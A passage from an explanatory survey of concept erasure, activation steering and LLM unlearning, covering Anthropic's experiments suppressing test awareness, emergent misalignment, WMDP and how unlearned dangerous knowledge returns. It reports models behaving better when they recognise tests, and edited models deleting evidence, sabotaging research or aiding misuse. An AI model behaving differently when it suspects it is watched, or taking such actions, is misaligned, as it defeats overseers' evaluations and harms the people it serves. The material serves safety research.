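The studies disagree partly because they edited different things. Huan and colleagues chose attention heads for their effect on lying, whereas Nyoma chose a direction that distinguished two kinds of prompt. Both measured whether the edit restored the right answer, while the Gemma study's main measure counted any change between "True" and "False". The models also differed in size, so we can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences.

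### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model may behave better in a safety test because it recognises the test. Researchers can investigate this by subtracting a vector that represents being tested, but subtracting the vector doesn't erase the concept.

Suppose an activation's component along such a vector is 3 for prompts that resemble tests and 1 for ordinary prompts. Subtracting 4 from each gives −1 and −3, which still differ by 2, so a new probe can distinguish the prompts as well as before. Erasure with LEACE would instead set both components to their average, which is 2 if the two kinds of prompt are equally common.

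Subtraction therefore resembles a swap towards "not a test", whereas erasure leaves the model unable to tell whether it is being tested. Subtraction suits a safety evaluation better because the evaluator wants to know how the model acts when a situation seems real.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a safety report on the model, describes an experiment of this kind. The experiment used 100 scenarios that tempt the model into misbehavior such as deleting evidence before a compliance check. The unedited model took no misaligned actions, and in over 80% of cases it wrote that it might be in a test.

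Anthropic then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every position in the text. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fictional content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation. Subtracting any of the vectors made the model mention being tested less often. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%.

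As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misaligned actions, so general damage probably doesn't explain the effects of the chosen features. The control is weaker for the vectors from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't match their sizes. Anthropic also adjusted the strength of the edits to produce visible effects, so the highest rate may be partly due to selection.

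Suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but had no effect in scenarios about financial crimes. It affected an earlier version of the model more than the final one. Anthropic thinks this suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it is aware of being tested. It acknowledges that the vectors could also represent something related to ethics, but considers this less likely because the prompts and features don't refer to good or bad behaviour. However, one of the most effective features represented "fake or suspicious content" and promoted words such as "fraud". Subtracting it could make the model less wary of wrongdoing whether or not it recognises a test. A useful control would be to subtract the same feature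 in situations the model already treats as real. If its conduct worsened just as much, awareness of testing would not explain the result.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without any edit. In 1,000 runs of the earlier version, they predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance among runs where the model didn't mention being tested. This supports a small role for the features in ordinary runs.

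*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar result for a later Anthropic model. Suppressing directions associated with awareness of testing increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model.

Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering models towards awareness increased their harmful compliance on hypothetical tasks. On tasks based on real data, the effect varied between models, and steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled its harmful compliance. A model that suspects a test may refuse a harmful request for that reason, or comply because it thinks the test has no real consequences.

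These experiments have no known answer to check against. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* provides one by training a model to write type hints (annotations in Python code) during evaluation but not after deployment. Adding a steering vector during evaluation made the model act as if it were deployed. The method can therefore reveal behaviour that depends on recognising a test, at least when researchers have trained that dependence into the model.

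### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers can also remove a concept while a model is learning. Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent such side effects. Researchers identify directions in the model's activations that seem to represent unwanted concepts, project them out throughout fine-tuning, and stop projecting them out once training ends. The method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the fine-tuning task.

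The projection limits what training can change. Each update to a layer's weights is proportional to the activation the layer receives. If that activation has no component along a direction, training can't strengthen the layer's response to that direction. The finished model can still represent the concept, but fine-tuning has not made the next layer use it more.

During training, the model may still learn another way to represent the concept, as a network did when Fel and colleagues trained it with an eraser in place. A fall in misaligned answers shows that blocking the chosen directions changed what the model learned, but not that the original model relied on those directions or that the trained model would need them.

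### What a null result would license

Jayabahu also tried to delete the truth from Gemma-2-9B's activations, using INLP to remove up to eight directions, and the model still told allies the truth in at least 99.8% of trials. However, a new probe could still detect the truth after eight directions were removed, with an AUROC of 0.997 at layer 24 and about 0.61 at layer 32, where probes trained on shuffled labels rarely exceeded 0.58. Jayabahu therefore draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the truth.

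In a simpler version of the game, copying the whole activation from a conversation with an ally into one with a rival changed the answer more than 95% of the time. This rules out the explanation that behaviour stayed the same after deletion because the model ignores that position.

A better null result would need an eraser trained on data in which truth, prescribed answer and prompt style vary separately, along with the usual checks for nonlinear traces and redundant copies of the concept. The same procedure should also change the behaviour of a model known to depend on the concept, such as the one trained to write type hints only during evaluation.

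A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a fall in how often it mentions tests isn't enough to show that erasure removed its awareness of being tested. The number of scenarios also matters. If a model takes no misaligned actions in 100 independent scenarios, its true rate of misaligned actions could still be as high as 3%, which may be too high for a model that handles millions of requests.

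A convincing null result for deception would show that the model's false answers don't need the erased representation, but it would not show that the model is honest. Shkolnikov's coin-flipping system, for example, would mislead people a quarter of the time even though it has no representation of deception to erase.

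## Erasing dangerous knowledge

Developers also want to stop chatbots from helping people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. One approach, called unlearning, is to remove a model's knowledge of these subjects. LEACE can't do this directly, because knowledge isn't a labelled property of the input. Knowledge of virology, for example, is a large collection of facts that a model learned in training and stores in its weights, the fixed numbers that each layer uses to turn one activation into the next.

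Suppose a layer receives (1, 0) when a question is about France and (0, 1) when it is about Spain. Its weights turn the first entry into a score for "Paris" and the second into a score for "Madrid". If the two countries are equally common, erasing the country with LEACE turns both activations into (0.5, 0.5). The two capitals then get the same score, and the model can't answer either question. But the weights still link France to Paris, so the model answers correctly again as soon as we stop editing the activations. To remove only the capital of France, we could set the weight between the first entry and "Paris" to zero. The model could still give the capital of Spain, and restoring the capital of France would require changing the weights again.

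Researchers could instead label each input as dangerous or harmless and erase that label from the model's activations. This would also leave the facts in place, and it could disable refusals.

### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge related to dangerous information but leave out the most dangerous information, so the test can be public. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous.

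They also developed an unlearning method that changes the weights, training the model to produce different activations for texts on dangerous subjects while keeping its activations for ordinary text the same. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, dropped from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

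Linear probes did barely better than chance at reading the right answers from the edited model's activations. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. But a nonlinear probe might have succeeded, and any probe reads only what the model computes for a question, not everything its weights could compute. In the capitals example, a probe of the layer's output would fail after LEACE even though the weights are unchanged.

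A model can beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology could still use such cues. A score near 25%, the level of random guessing, may therefore mean that the edit also disrupted how the model handles multiple-choice questions.

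### A similar drop with the knowledge still in place

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, lowered the same model's cybersecurity score without changing any weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the texts to be forgotten into groups by topic, and average the model's activations for each group at an early layer.
2. When a question arrives, use a separate small model to compare it with each group. If no group is similar enough, run the main model as usual.
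3. Otherwise, average the matching groups' directions and remove the part that lies along the average activation for ordinary text. Subtract a multiple of what remains from the question's activation.
4. Rescale the result to the activation's original length, because a change in length can disrupt later layers.

Zephyr's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. A score of 26.5% is about 526 right answers out of 1,987. Guessing would give about 497, and chance could easily explain the difference.

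The second step may explain the small loss on MMLU better than the edit itself does. In tests on a smaller model with a different benchmark, applying a single direction to every input reduced general performance to zero. The MMLU result therefore suggests that the method usually doesn't apply the edit to ordinary questions, not that the edit would be harmless if it did.

Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content remains in the weights and that removing the stored directions restores the original model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this behavioural suppression rather than true removal. Changing Zephyr's weights lowered its score to 24.9%, and redirecting its activations lowered it to 26.5%. Redirecting activations leaves the knowledge in place, so a score near 25% can't show that changing the weights removed it.

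A stricter test of behaviour has the same weakness. Turani and colleagues also used their method on models that had learned facts about fictional authors. For the smaller of two sets of authors, a statistical test found no significant difference between the redirected model's answer probabilities and those of a model never trained on these authors, even though the redirected model's weights still contained the facts.

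### Traces in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for knowledge in the weights themselves. An MLP layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix shows which words the vector promotes. For example, one vector promoted "Harry", "wand" and other words related to Harry Potter.

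The researchers found 285 such vectors in Llama 2 and OLMo, each with 7 billion parameters. They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about its concept much more than its answers about other concepts. They then tested several unlearning methods.

Methods based on ordinary fine-tuning greatly changed Llama 2's answers about the target concepts but hardly changed the vectors. About 198 of the 200 words that each vector promoted most strongly stayed the same. Damaging the vectors directly left only about 22 of the 200 words in place, but it changed the answers less than fine-tuning did, probably because other weights also contained knowledge of the concept.

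The intact vectors still seemed to matter. Most of the prompts designed to get around the unlearning made these vectors more active, and damaging a concept's vector made such prompts less successful.

Hong and colleagues examined only MLP layers and only concepts with an easily recognisable vector. An unchanged vector is good evidence that some knowledge remains, but a changed one doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) also warns against treating internal checks as proof that knowledge has been deleted.

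### What comes back after further training

Researchers can also train an unlearned model further and see whether the knowledge returns. If the new training data contains the missing facts, the model may have learned them again. If the knowledge returns even though the data doesn't contain those facts, it probably remained in the weights after unlearning.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested this on two-layer networks whose weights can be read directly. Each network learned to detect several logical clauses, such as "inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". The researchers then made it stop detecting one clause in one of three ways:

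- Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong.
- The task vector method finds the weight change that strengthens detection of the clause, then applies the reverse change.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using data without the clause.

In the table, a weight distance of 0 means the weights for the clause point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular to that direction. The third column gives the median number of passes through the data needed to relearn the clause from examples of it. The last column gives the share of runs in which the clause returned within 60 passes of training only on other clauses.

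| Method | Weight distance | Passes to relearn | Returned after training on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

The distilled network had never seen the clause but learned it in only 17 passes, so recovery after training on the missing material is weak evidence that the knowledge was still there. Training on other clauses distinguished the methods much more clearly. This training also moved the weights almost exactly back along the path of the erasure, so random drift is unlikely to explain the recovery.

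An independent researcher tested six versions of Llama 3 8B, each made to unlearn dangerous biology by a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on biology questions, and the unlearned versions scored between 26% and 35%. Further training on unrelated material raised all six scores, by 5 to 41 points. One version also gained 30 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so it was probably recovering from general damage.

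The researcher also deleted directions from the activations to check whether the models still knew the answers but were refusing to give them. Deleting a direction cleanly stopped refusals in only one version, and the biology score didn't rise in that version. A different deletion recovered between 19% and 64% of the lost accuracy in four versions, while control deletions had no significant effect. Since a deletion can't supply facts about biology, any knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights.

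But multiple-choice scores can exaggerate recovery too. In two of the versions, the researcher read the models' explanations for answers that had changed. Only 40% to 47% of these explanations supported the right answer, compared with 60% to 63% for questions the models had answered correctly throughout.

### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) attributes the reversals to damage to general abilities. Training a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" also changes weights that it uses for other capitals. In the paper's example, this weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as the fact being removed. Later training on almost any related text can repair the shared weights, which brings back the forgotten fact.

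Their method, CIR, uses projection to avoid this damage. A weight update depends on the activation that enters a layer and on a gradient, a vector showing how the layer's output should change. CIR removes the most common directions from both before calculating the update, so what remains is more specific to the target fact. Concept erasure applies a similar projection every time the model runs, whereas CIR applies it only during unlearning, which permanently changes the weights.

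In 50 runs with various settings, further training on other facts from the same field reversed only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. After this training, CIR's reduction in accuracy on biology questions was 80 times that of the best existing method. The ratio is so large mainly because the other method had almost no lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the other method lowered it by at most about 1.25 points.

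The main tests used only 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and measured recovery on a fifth of them. Sondej and Yang say that protecting a real model would require unlearning far more facts. They also expect the method to work less well on tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the relevant representations are common to many texts and CIR would leave them unchanged.

### Where the knowledge was held

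If editing one part of a model lowers its score, that does not prove that the knowledge was in that part. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) shows why. Most unlearning methods change MLP layers, but some knowledge may also be in the token embeddings, the vectors that a model first assigns to each token. The paper's method, EMBER, removes the parts of these vectors related to a target concept.

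They tested it on 18 everyday concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, using four-choice questions. They then trained each model on a few paragraphs about the concept. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 84.4%. RMU and CRISP are existing methods, and SNMF is an MLP edit that they combined with EMBER.

| Method | Score after erasure (%) | Score after relearning (%) |
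|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1 | 35 |

RMU alone brought the score below chance, but most of the accuracy later came back. SNMF and EMBER left a higher score, but it then rose by only 6 points. The score just after erasure therefore predicted poorly how well the erasure would last.

Editing the embeddings alone lowered the score to 45.8%, whereas adding noise to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%. The model's answers therefore depend on what EMBER removed, but the facts may not have been stored there. The embedding of "Hogwarts" may only help the model find facts about Harry Potter in later layers, just as the activation (1, 0) led to "Paris". Some of the resistance to relearning may come from damage to the model's handling of related words. After one edit to erase Valentine's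 Day, a request for a "romantic" film made the model repeat itself endlessly.

### Models that never learned the material

To tell whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge, researchers need to compare it with a model that never had it. O'Brien and colleagues trained such 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training, with no apparent loss of general ability.

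They compared these models with ones that had undergone circuit breaking, which changes a trained model's weights to scramble its activations on dangerous texts. On multiple-choice questions whose answers are hard to guess, the circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered models. But further training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, so those models still had the knowledge despite their lower scores. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

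The filtered models also withstood training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as the other methods could resist. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a second study that also found filtering much harder to undo. But filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, because filtering keeps facts out of the weights without affecting the model's ability to use facts it is given. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use dangerous information in the prompt.

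However, slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and also repeatedly trained them to predict medical text badly. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as it did after filtering alone. The extra training can't have removed knowledge that filtering had already kept out, so it must have made new knowledge harder to acquire. An unlearned model could be slow to relearn for the same reason, even if its weights still contained the facts.

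A fall in WMDP scores shows that a model no longer gives the right answers under the conditions of the test. The evidence that the knowledge was removed is stronger if training on unrelated material doesn't bring the answers back, and if the model learns the subject no faster than a model that was never trained on it.
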